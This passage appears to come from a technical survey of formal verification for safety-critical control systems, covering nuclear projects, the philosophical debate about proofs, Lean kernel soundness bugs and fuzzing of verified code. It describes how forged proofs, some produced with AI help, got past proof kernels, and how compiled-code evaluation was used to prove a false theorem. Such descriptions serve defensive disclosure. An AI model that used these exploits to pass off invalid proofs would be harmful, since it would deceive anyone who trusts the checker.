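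However, the chain's upper links, from English to structured descriptions, depend on people reading them correctly. Kiniry and Zeyda (2023) count just over a dozen specification and programming languages in HARDENS and acknowledge that automated tools only partly support the relations between them. The project also left out security engineering, as its leader notes in a talk abstract (Kiniry, in *High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety (HARDENS)*).

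The hardware was less complete than the models. The status report in the repository says the processor had been built and tested on an FPGA board, which holds a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Galois had only sketched the planned three-core chip and had not yet put it on the board. The trip system ran as an ordinary program on a Linux or Mac computer. The company's project page, also titled *HARDENS*, lists the three-core chip among the system's formally assured hardware, but the repository describes a plan to use proof only for the processor design and to test the chip as a whole.

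The regulator's assessment was favourable but cautious. Birla, Carte and colleagues (2024), in *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, call HARDENS a proof of concept. A separate research team had organised the HARDENS evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. This exposed some gaps, "mostly in secondary or supporting evidence", and the NRC began research to fill them. Birla and colleagues also warn that engineers in the nuclear industry may find the methods hard to use. They hoped that PROVERS, a US defence research programme, would help, since two of its teams planned small case studies based on HARDENS.

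Galois' *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power?* reports that Norway's Institute for Energy Technology organised a series of nuclear industry workshops in 2023, where participants used HARDENS to discuss whether proof could replace having several suppliers build the same subsystem independently. It also reports that Galois began another NRC project, SAFEFRAME, which adds safety analysis to HARDENS and examines how a regulator could review and certify such a design. HARDENS remains a demonstrator, and no reactor relies on it.

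### Model checking in Finland

Formal verification is now a routine part of work on nuclear plants in Finland. Since 2008, the research centre VTT has model-checked their safety logic at the request of the regulator and the plant owners. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports 66 confirmed design issues by 2020, from the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the renewal of the control systems at Loviisa 1 and 2, and the planned Hanhikivi 1 plant. The protection system at Olkiluoto 3 uses Framatome's TELEPERM XS platform. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) explains that the platform's toolchain includes CompCert, a formally verified compiler.

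*Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (Pakonen, 2021) lists common features of 66 issues found in instrumentation and control (I&C) designs. A single issue can have more than one of these features. Most of the designs had already been through testing or other conventional checks.

| Feature | Issues |
|---|---|
| The system acts when it should not | 22 |
| The error depends on exact timing | 21 |
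| People do something ill-advised or at the wrong moment | 19 |
| The readings are physically unlikely | 14 |
| The error involves the handling of invalid signals | 6 |
| An output freezes permanently | 5 |

Many of these faults are hard to find by testing. A tester can check that a system acts on the right signal, but checking that no sequence of signals makes it act wrongly is much harder. About two-thirds of the faulty designs contained a memory element, and the same proportion contained a delay, so their behaviour depended on past inputs as well as current ones.

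The consequences VTT assessed ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function or a possible leak of radioactive material. At Loviisa, the findings led to changes in the reactor trip system and the power control system.

In one published example, a device should start when a measurement is below 8 and stop when it is above 10. The logic takes readings from four sensors, using the second-lowest to decide whether to start and the second-highest to decide whether to stop. The second-lowest reading is below 8 exactly when at least two readings are below 8, so this is a two-out-of-four vote for starting. Likewise, the second-highest reading gives a two-out-of-four vote for stopping.

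VTT used the model checker NuSMV to check that the start and stop commands are never active together. NuSMV found a counterexample in 14 seconds, in a model with about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ reachable states. Suppose the four readings are 7, 7, 11 and 11. The second-lowest is 7, so the logic issues a start command, and the second-highest is 11, so it also issues a stop command.

Each vote works correctly by itself, and a proof about either one would succeed. The error appears only when the two commands reach the same device. This requires at least two sensors to be wrong, and Pakonen considers it highly unlikely. Even so, the design has to specify which command takes priority, and the original design did not.

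VTT's models usually contain only the logic, not the plant, so the readings can take any values at any moment. Leaving NAT out of the Darlington equation had the same effect. Allowing any values makes the search more thorough, but it also produces counterexamples that could hardly occur in a real plant. In one, a function should start when a measurement drops below 10 and stop when it drops below 8. If the measurement falls from above 10 to below 8 within a single processing cycle, the function never starts. An engineer then has to judge whether the measurement could fall that fast in the plant.

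Other errors can occur without unusual readings. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes logic that should let operators disconnect only one of three redundant subsystems at a time for maintenance. The logic checked that no more than one switch was on. If an operator turned one switch off at exactly the moment another went on, the logic never detected two active switches, so the operator could disconnect all three subsystems by repeating this. In another design, an operator could prevent an alarm from appearing by pressing the acknowledge button before the alarm occurred.

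VTT has since extended the work to the renewal of Olkiluoto 1 and 2, and *Formal safety assessment methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP* reports similar errors there. A doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), reports that VTT has found over a hundred design issues in total, including some from railways.

These numbers don't include the errors that the method missed. A model checker checks only the properties that an analyst thinks to specify. In one recent project, an analyst checked whether a valve command could switch on and off endlessly, but only because a research study had found a related fault. The command could do so, and the same pattern appeared in several functions of the system. VTT's industrial projects up to 2021 also assumed that the hardware never failed, although Pakonen and Buzhinsky (2019),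 in *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking*, had begun to include hardware failures in research models.

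## The argument that a proof covers a model and never a machine

The proofs and searches in the nuclear projects all applied to descriptions, such as a design document at Darlington or a logic diagram in Finland. Between 1979 and 1990, several critics argued that this limits what program verification can achieve, and some concluded that the whole field was a mistake. They started from different premises, some of which have held up much better than others.

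### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins by describing how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues, who look for mistakes. If they find none, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process finds errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

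They argued that program proofs get no such attention because the proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification. Nobody would read the verification, so people could only accept it on faith or reject it.

This conclusion assumes that only human readers can establish trust in a proof. The main reply is that a machine can check the steps. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) recall two early versions of this reply. W. D. Maurer compared a verifier to a compiler, whose output programmers trust without reading. Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that this is not a matter for "a general election".

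De Millo and colleagues considered automation, but much of their case was that no program could produce formal proofs unaided. A proof assistant's kernel only has to check them. De Millo and colleagues also thought formal proofs would be impossibly long, and cited an estimate of two thousand pages for one of Ramanujan's conjectures. Asperti and colleagues answer that a checker can reuse lemmas it has already checked, so it doesn't need every proof expanded down to the axioms. By 2009, several large theorems, including the four-colour theorem, had machine-checked proofs.

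A traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. Asperti and colleagues also take up the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's suggestion that a computer could do the certifying while people look for the explanation. For a reactor trip system, certification is more urgent than explanation, but someone still has to read the statement being certified.

De Millo and colleagues also predicted, wrongly, that an automatic verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real system. They argued that real specifications are long and change constantly, and that changing a single line could make the old proof useless. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, with more than 3,000 pay rates. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, cites the counterexample of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof covering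 all its functions. At Darlington, the team could rerun its automated proofs overnight after a change. Still, the payroll example is a good argument for keeping a checker small.

Their objection about the origin of specifications is harder to answer. A requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so at some point a person has to get from one to the other informally. Maurer accepted this, and held that a proof of correctness has a formal step and an informal step, neither of which is valid without the other.

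They also argued that comparing a program with its specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when the two disagree, someone changes one to fit the other. The braking checker's code theorem is an extreme case because its code and specification share one inequality. If an engineer got a sign wrong in both places, the theorem would still hold. The stopping theorem would expose the mistake because its requirement doesn't come from the code.

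De Millo and colleagues also worried that designers who believe a program cannot fail won't prepare for failure. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect: the more firmly designers believe in a system, the worse its eventual failure. Better proof tools don't remove this danger, and might increase it by making designers more confident.

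### The model between the program and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The rising moon was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat decided that an attack was unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a proof of the warning program would not have prevented the false alarm. Before writing a program, designers decide which features of the world it will take into account. These features make up a model, and the designers write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. If the model leaves out the moon, a proof that the program meets its specification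 won't take the moon into account either.

Smith also gives everyday examples, such as some traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road. These lights often miss bicycles, which contain too little iron. Their designers modelled traffic as cars, but the lights control real junctions that bicycles also use.

Even within the model, a proof only compares two descriptions. Smith imagines a program that factors a number C. Its specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct and then runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. After the programmer rules out 1, the next version could return −1 and −14. Both versions meet their specifications. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

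Smith's argument depends most on the premise that logic can relate a program to a model but not the model to the world. Simulation has the same limit, because a simulated world contains only what its designers put there. He concluded that a proof can supplement but not replace experience with the real system.

The premise is true, but its practical importance varies. Engineers can include more of the world in the model, as the stopping theorem does with the vehicle's motion and brakes. They can then test the added assumptions by measurement, for example by braking a real train on a wet rail. This never makes the model complete, but it gives engineers specific things to check. Smith thought modelling works better where the relevant objects and relationships are clear and regular, as with aircraft approaching an airport, than where human intentions matter. Braking a train is closer to the airport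 case, whereas deciding whether a radar echo means war depends heavily on human intentions.

Smith also thought that trying to prove a program correct was very useful, because it forces people to make their model explicit and often uncovers bugs.

### A running program as a physical object

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer has physical causes and effects, so he held that no deduction could guarantee what it would do. He wrote that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

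The article provoked angry letters and some careful replies. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the dispute in 1989. He reports a summary of Fetzer's argument by three critics, Bevier, M. K. Smith and Young:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee a program's performance by mathematics.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which it can.
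3. Since no guarantee is available, trying to get one gains little and may do a lot of harm.

Fetzer called the summary reasonable, provided that statement 1 described what supporters of verification believed. His main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. But Hoare's position was more qualified than the short quotations suggested. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter to Barwise's column that Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment", which Barwise had left out when he quoted it. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare had also written that computers are mathematical machines, but immediately added that all the actual evidence was against this.

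Statement 2 is right if a guarantee means certainty about a physical object. Bevier and his co-authors replied that verification aims instead to predict very accurately how programs will behave on computers. A physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the logical function it stands for, but they considered the difference too small to matter. They said that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. John Dobson and Brian Randell criticised both sides, arguing that supporters had oversold verification and that Fetzer had misread what a proof offers. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

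*Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019) gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that no proof can ever apply to a running program. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the reactor trips or it does not trip", any program running on any computer meets it, and the proof takes one step. This argument is little help with a real checker, though, because a useful specification rules out some outputs and a broken processor could produce one of them.

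The weakest part of Fetzer's argument is the move from statement 2 to statement 3. Barwise points out that all applied mathematics has the limitation in statement 2. An engineer proves something about a model, and the result carries over to the world if the model fits well enough. Usually nobody can prove that it fits, but experience can give good reasons to believe it does. Dudley's example was a satellite. Someone might predict its orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be.

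Barwise argued that computers are unusually well suited to modelling because people build them and understand how they work. He was less optimistic about modelling their surroundings, since a good model of a computer system may need to include what its users believe, want and are physically able to do. He thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison. He therefore distinguished program correctness from computer system correctness, which requires the whole installation to do its job in the world. He also accused people on both sides of sometimes confusing a model with the thing it represents.

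As Paulson observes, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers still test code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations the proof doesn't cover, and the system's speed. They also test verified code to check that its interface is what people intended. But tests can miss failures that occur only under very specific conditions. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that might drive beautifully but explode when exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it, so a short test reveals less about it than a short drive reveals about an ordinary car.

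By 1990 the disagreement had narrowed. In an online exchange (Fetzer and Martin 1990), Fetzer distinguished claiming that a proof absolutely guarantees a program's performance from claiming that it gives relative, inconclusive evidence. The question then is how confident people need to be, and Fetzer added that they cannot know how a system will perform without testing it. Charlie Martin replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it".

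### VIPER

While the philosophers were arguing, a British microprocessor called VIPER was on sale. Its promoters advertised a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, had designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. The designers kept it simple to make verification easier, and even left out interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another.

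The design was described at several levels, and the top level specified what each instruction should do. The next level was a state machine that carried out instructions in steps, followed by a block diagram of registers and other components, and then the logic gates. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the state machine implemented the top-level specification. She then proved part of the connection between these two levels and the block diagram. The laboratory relied on simulation and other checks for the step from the block diagram to the gates.

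In a 1989 paper on the notion of proof in hardware verification, Cohn explained that logic cannot be applied to a physical chip or to a designer's intention. A proof relates one model of a chip to another, and both may differ from what the designer wanted and from what the factory made. Paulson, a colleague of Cohn's, contrasts her paper with Fetzer's, saying that hers avoids philosophy and concentrates on claims that exaggerated what people had verified.

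Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to market VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that claims about the chip's proof had misled the company. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what a seller may mean by "proved".

More work could have closed the gap in VIPER's advertised proof between the block diagram and the gates, since both are formal descriptions, but no proof could have closed the gap between the gate description and a manufactured chip. Fetzer's argument concerns only the second gap, which every processor has, so it would not have helped a buyer see that VIPER's proof was incomplete. To see that, a buyer needed to know which descriptions the proof connected.

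### Guarantees with stated assumptions

What was left of the dispute after these replies is now a standard way to describe guarantees for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, write it as a formula:

```text
(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A)  ⇒  (w, e ⊨ G)
```

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is a model, and x stands for anything else used in the design, such as calibration records. Together they satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, which someone can prove mathematically. On the right, w is the real system and e is the environment in which it operates. G is the operational guarantee, a claim about what the system does in that environment. The assumptions, A, connect the two sides, so they apply to m, x, w and e together, written as u.

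For the braking checker, Ĝ is the stopping theorem, and G is the claim that a particular train stops before a particular signal. A includes the claims that the brakes deliver at least the deceleration b and that the speed reading is accurate. The formula is close to the older reference model of Gunter and colleagues, but it shows more clearly that the proof and the conclusion are about different objects.

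It also leaves people with the hard task of choosing A. The implication is useful only if A includes everything the real system needs for the guarantee to carry over, and the formula cannot show whether A omits something relevant, such as the moon. Li and colleagues do require each assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable, meaning that it could be true and that evidence could show it to be false. This excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no measurement could contradict.

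To find out which assumptions researchers actually state, Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and the monitoring of systems while they run. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common type of guarantee. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label, and grouped the 637 labels into four categories:

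| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, including its structure and accuracy | 53.8% |
| Outside constraints, such as other agents, people and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical matters, such as actuators, timing and starting state | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Assumptions about sensing were scarce, even where a guarantee depended directly on the quality of the measurements. Safety guarantees had fewer assumptions about sensing than about the system's starting state. Li and colleagues suggest that many analyses tacitly assume accurate sensing. As a better example, they cite a safety proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that allows for lost measurements. One version of its assumption is that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer can compare this limit with a sensor's records, which would be impossible if the paper had treated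 the reading as the true value.

These percentages describe what papers state, and engineers may know much more about the systems they build. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may explain some omissions. They assigned the labels by hand and may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad label for abstraction. Even so, a reader applying one of these guarantees to a real plant needs the assumptions in writing. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, missing readings and delay, and show how the guarantee changes as sensing gets worse.

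## From the proved program to the program that runs

The assumptions that Li and colleagues collected concern models, sensors and physical processes. They matter only if the program running in the plant is the program the theorem describes. That is a further assumption, and it depends on the kernel that accepted the proof, the axioms the proof uses, the compiler, the runtime library, the code around the checker and the processor's number format.

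### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

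*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces the error to how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested if one of those ways puts the new type inside another data type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the nested part with a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead.

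Some data types have a parameter that their values never use. The kernel dropped such a parameter when it built the auxiliary type, so it did not type-check the expression supplied for that parameter. An ill-typed expression there could lead to a proof of False, the proposition that is never true. Every statement follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Nanoda did check the missing parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify which type of structure a field belonged to when an expression extracted that field. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the hidden expression extracted a field of one structure from a value of a different one. Lean never checked this expression, and the old nanoda checked it but accepted it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the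 Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

This bug posed little risk to an engineer writing an honest proof about a braking checker, because Lean's front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's language, catches the ill-typed expression. To exploit the bug, someone has to write a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. The risk was greater for anyone accepting proofs from an untrusted supplier or an AI system, because the exploit also worked against the comparison tool that the Lean manual recommends for such proofs (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

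Some people suggested restricting which programs can send input to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's stored proof files directly or modify memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on other software to filter them.

### What a second kernel adds

De Moura considers the Collatz case evidence that independent kernels work, since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. But users have to keep both programs up to date, and the second kernel has to be independent. Mario Carneiro's checker, the subject of *Lean4Lean* (2024), had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel. Carneiro is proving that his checker correctly implements Lean's logic. That proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed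 the bug.

The report prompted Daniel Selsam of OpenAI to look for more errors in the kernel, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August it had found several, and nanoda caught them all. Three weeks later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) described another bogus proof that both kernels accepted. Each could fail to recognise that a certain expression stood for a proposition, and so allowed a step that the logic forbids. A second kernel gives less protection against mistakes like this, which two programmers can make independently.

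The same release fixed two problems beneath the kernel:

- Lean's runtime counts how many references there are to each object in memory, and the 32-bit counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of False.
- Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, had bugs that could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases.

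Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so the first problem did not affect it, and any kernel that does not use GMP would catch errors caused by the second. This is a good reason to write a second kernel in a different language with different libraries. The two problems also show that a kernel of a few thousand lines relies on much more code than its own.

AI systems found many of the bugs from these months. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three more from adversarial testing with AI. A more thorough search probably explains the cluster of reports, since some of the faults were in old code. One official version from before the fixes, 4.28.0, still accepts the hidden expression from the Collatz exploit.

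Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs 36 checkers, including variants of the same program, on a shared set of proofs. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Because these include known exploits, the perfect score is better evidence that the kernel is free of known bugs than that it is free of undiscovered ones. The Lean manual now lists two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, among those supplied with Lean.

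### Placeholders and extra axioms

A theorem can also pass a sound kernel while depending on Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step, which users write as `sorry`. Suppose a programmer leaves the proof of the braking checker's code theorem unfinished and uses it in another theorem:

```lean
theorem check_correct (A b e v d : ℚ) :
    check A b e v d = .allow ↔
      2*b*d ≥ v^2 + (A + b)*(A*e^2 + 2*e*v) := by
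  sorry

theorem allow_has_room (A b e v d : ℚ)
    (h : check A b e v d = .allow) :
    2*b*d ≥ v^2 + (A + b)*(A*e^2 + 2*e*v) :=
  (check_correct A b e v d).mp h

#print axioms allow_has_room
```

In the editor, the second theorem gets the usual double check marks because its own proof is complete. The problem appears in the last line, which lists `sorryAx` among the axioms. A finished proof should depend on no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard in Lean's logic. Any other axiom needs an explanation. For example, a project may have declared an axiom about its hardware, and the theorem then holds only if that axiom is true.

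Checking a long calculation step by step in Lean's kernel can be slow, so Lean can instead run compiled code and accept the answer. It records each such answer as a new axiom, and the compiler becomes part of the trusted base.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a text function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. When one byte was requested at an enormous position in a text, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. By evaluating the function both ways, the company proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The kernel was working correctly, and anyone who printed the proof's axioms could see the extra one.

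That list covers only proofs. If a checker in a plant used the same function, the proof of its theorem could be complete and use only the three standard axioms, and the compiled checker could still return the wrong text.

### Fuzzing a verified compression library

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April of that year, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures.

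In the post's experiment, a Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with several tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

One fault was in Lean's runtime, in the function that reserves memory for byte arrays. This function adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping to the requested size. If a program requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number an unsigned 64-bit integer can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the caller may try to read a whole file into them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so any Lean program that requested an array of that size.

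The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. It read the size of the compressed data from the file and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a stated data size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The same unchecked number could also trigger the runtime fault, so a simple check in the unproved parser would have stopped both attacks.

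The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears. The tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even without a proof. The agent credited much of the result to the type system. A run that returned the wrong data without crashing would have contradicted the theorem, but memory checkers do not check for that.

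### Earlier tests of verified software

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) put CompCert, the verified C compiler used in the TELEPERM XS toolchain, through a more informative test. They used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested.

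"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (Yang et al., 2011) reports errors in CompCert's front end, which was unverified at the time. It also reports that CompCert could generate a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit because its writers expected the assembler, a later tool, to reject such instructions, which it did. About six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, but testing did find such bugs in the same part of every other compiler.

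Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports the 16 bugs they found, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the system to the network and files | 11 |
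| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

A specific search for errors in the proved protocols found none. Most of the bugs found came from wrong assumptions about the operating system or the network, such as how large a message could be.

### What the pattern in these bugs supports

In lean-zip, CompCert and the three distributed systems, nobody found a proved component violating the theorem proved about it. The faults were in unproved code, in tools, and in specifications, and many occurred where proved code exchanges data with something else.

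Part of this pattern follows from logic. If a theorem is true and its assumptions hold, no test can contradict it, so any fault must come from a false assumption or from something the theorem doesn't cover. The tests are still useful because they could have revealed that a proof was not genuine, and they show which assumptions fail in practice.

Only the Csmith study compares verified and unverified software under the same test, so it gives the best evidence that proof prevented errors other developers made. The lean-zip experiment had no unverified counterpart. The distributed systems were research prototypes, and their unproved connecting code had probably received much less attention than the parts their developers wanted to publish. None of the studies establishes how many faults remained, so their counts of the faults found don't give a failure rate for a checker in a plant.

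They also concern programs much larger than a typical checker. But even in the braking checker, the code to read the sensors, convert the units and send the brake command would be longer than the policy itself, so a proof of the policy alone could leave most of the installed program unproved.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

A project can at least publish what it leaves unproved. The seL4 developers do this for their operating system kernel (which is the core of an operating system and unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). For the original version, on ARM processors, the proof that the C code meets its specification assumes the following:

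- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct access to hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches and memory-translation tables correctly.
- The hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it. A random bit flip in memory therefore falls outside the proof.
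- No other device writes to the kernel's memory. Devices such as network cards can often write to memory without involving the processor, so engineers have to disable this feature or restrict it with separate hardware.

The first version of the proof, in 2009, also assumed that the compiler and linker were correct. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein later removed that assumption for the ARM version by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

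A braking checker would need most of the same assumptions. For example, if a network card could write to the checker's memory, it could replace the stored braking rate of 5 m/s² with 50, and the checker would then run as proved but with the wrong rate.

### When the numbers do not fit

The braking checker's code theorem uses rational numbers, which can be as large as necessary. Small processors usually work with integers of fixed size. A signed 16-bit integer holds values from −32,768 to 32,767, so a programmer might store a speed of 20 m/s as 2,000 cm/s, which fits easily. Its square does not:

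```c
int v = 2000;              /* 20 m/s in cm/s */
long v_squared = v * v;    /* 2304 if int has 16 bits */
```

The correct square is 4,000,000. A 16-bit result keeps only the remainder after division by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Since 4,000,000 = 61 × 65,536 + 2,304, the result is 2,304. `v_squared` is large enough to hold the correct answer, but the processor multiplies in 16 bits before copying the result into it. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, but the result usually wraps around in this way.

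Suppose the program calculates everything else correctly. In centimetres, with the earlier values of A = 200, b = 500 and e = 0.1, the right-hand side of the checker's inequality should be

4,000,000 + 700 × 402 = 4,281,400

Dividing by 2b = 1,000 gives the familiar 42.8 m. With the wrapped square, the right-hand side is

2,304 + 700 × 402 = 283,704

The checker therefore lets the vehicle accelerate with only 2.84 m left. At 20 m/s with 10 m left, for example, it allows acceleration, although the vehicle would pass the stop point at more than 17 m/s even if it braked immediately.

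The code theorem still holds for the function on rational numbers, but the processor runs a different function. Testing at walking pace would not expose the difference, because the square of the speed fits in a signed 16-bit integer up to 181 cm/s. At 256 cm/s, the square wraps around to zero.

Using 32-bit integers for the multiplication removes this error at any speed a train could reach. Rounding errors remain. For example, if the program dropped the fraction, it would store a speed of 20.009 m/s as 2,000 cm/s. The safe choice is to round speed up and distance down. A proof that covers these details has to describe the fixed-size integers and show that the integer checker allows acceleration only when the rational one would.

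### Finding overflows with ESBMC-Arduino

Automatic tools can search for this kind of error. In *ESBMC-Arduino*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) adapted a model checker for the small industrial computers that run machinery, especially cheap ones based on Arduino boards. ESBMC-Arduino uses the board's actual integer size, whereas most verification tools for these computers' programs treat integers as unlimited or assume a convenient size. It also limits each sensor reading to values the board's hardware can produce.

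The main example is an alarm for a water tank. The sensor gives a reading from 0 to 1,023, which the program multiplies by 100 and scales to a percentage. The alarm should sound at 80%. The tool proves that it does with 32-bit integers, but with 16-bit integers it finds a failure at a reading of 898, when the tank is about 88% full. The product, 89,800, wraps around to 24,264, so the program calculates a level of 23% and the alarm doesn't sound.

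The alarm could not sound at any water level, because a signed 16-bit product cannot exceed 32,767, which scales to about 32%. One test with a full tank on the real board would have revealed the fault. Testing the same program on a desktop computer would have missed it because integers there are larger.

Dantas and colleagues also ran the tool on 123 programs written by other people. When they set the integer size to 16 bits but let the sensor readings take any value, the tool reported overflows in 54 programs. All 54 reports were false alarms. A typical program subtracted 5 from a reading, which would overflow if the reading were −32,764, a value the sensor hardware cannot produce. After they limited the readings to between 0 and 1,023, all 54 reports disappeared.

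| Verdict | Any reading | Realistic readings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 32 | 32 |
| Undecided | 37 | 91 |
| Unsafe | 54 | 0 |

The 54 programs became "undecided" because the tool could not complete a proof for them. A second model checker, CBMC, also found no overflow in them with realistic readings, but it searched only a limited number of steps. So ESBMC-Arduino can detect the fault in programs written to contain it, but it found no real example in the 123 programs, most of which contained on-off logic, timers and simple arithmetic. The researchers warn that the risk arises when a program multiplies a reading by about 33 or more, adds up many readings, or squares one, and the braking checker squares a reading.

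The tool also assumes that every integer input is a 10-bit sensor reading and limits its range accordingly. If an input is really a number received over a network, a verdict of "safe" may be wrong. The researchers did not run any of the programs on physical boards.

### Connecting the proof to the compiled program

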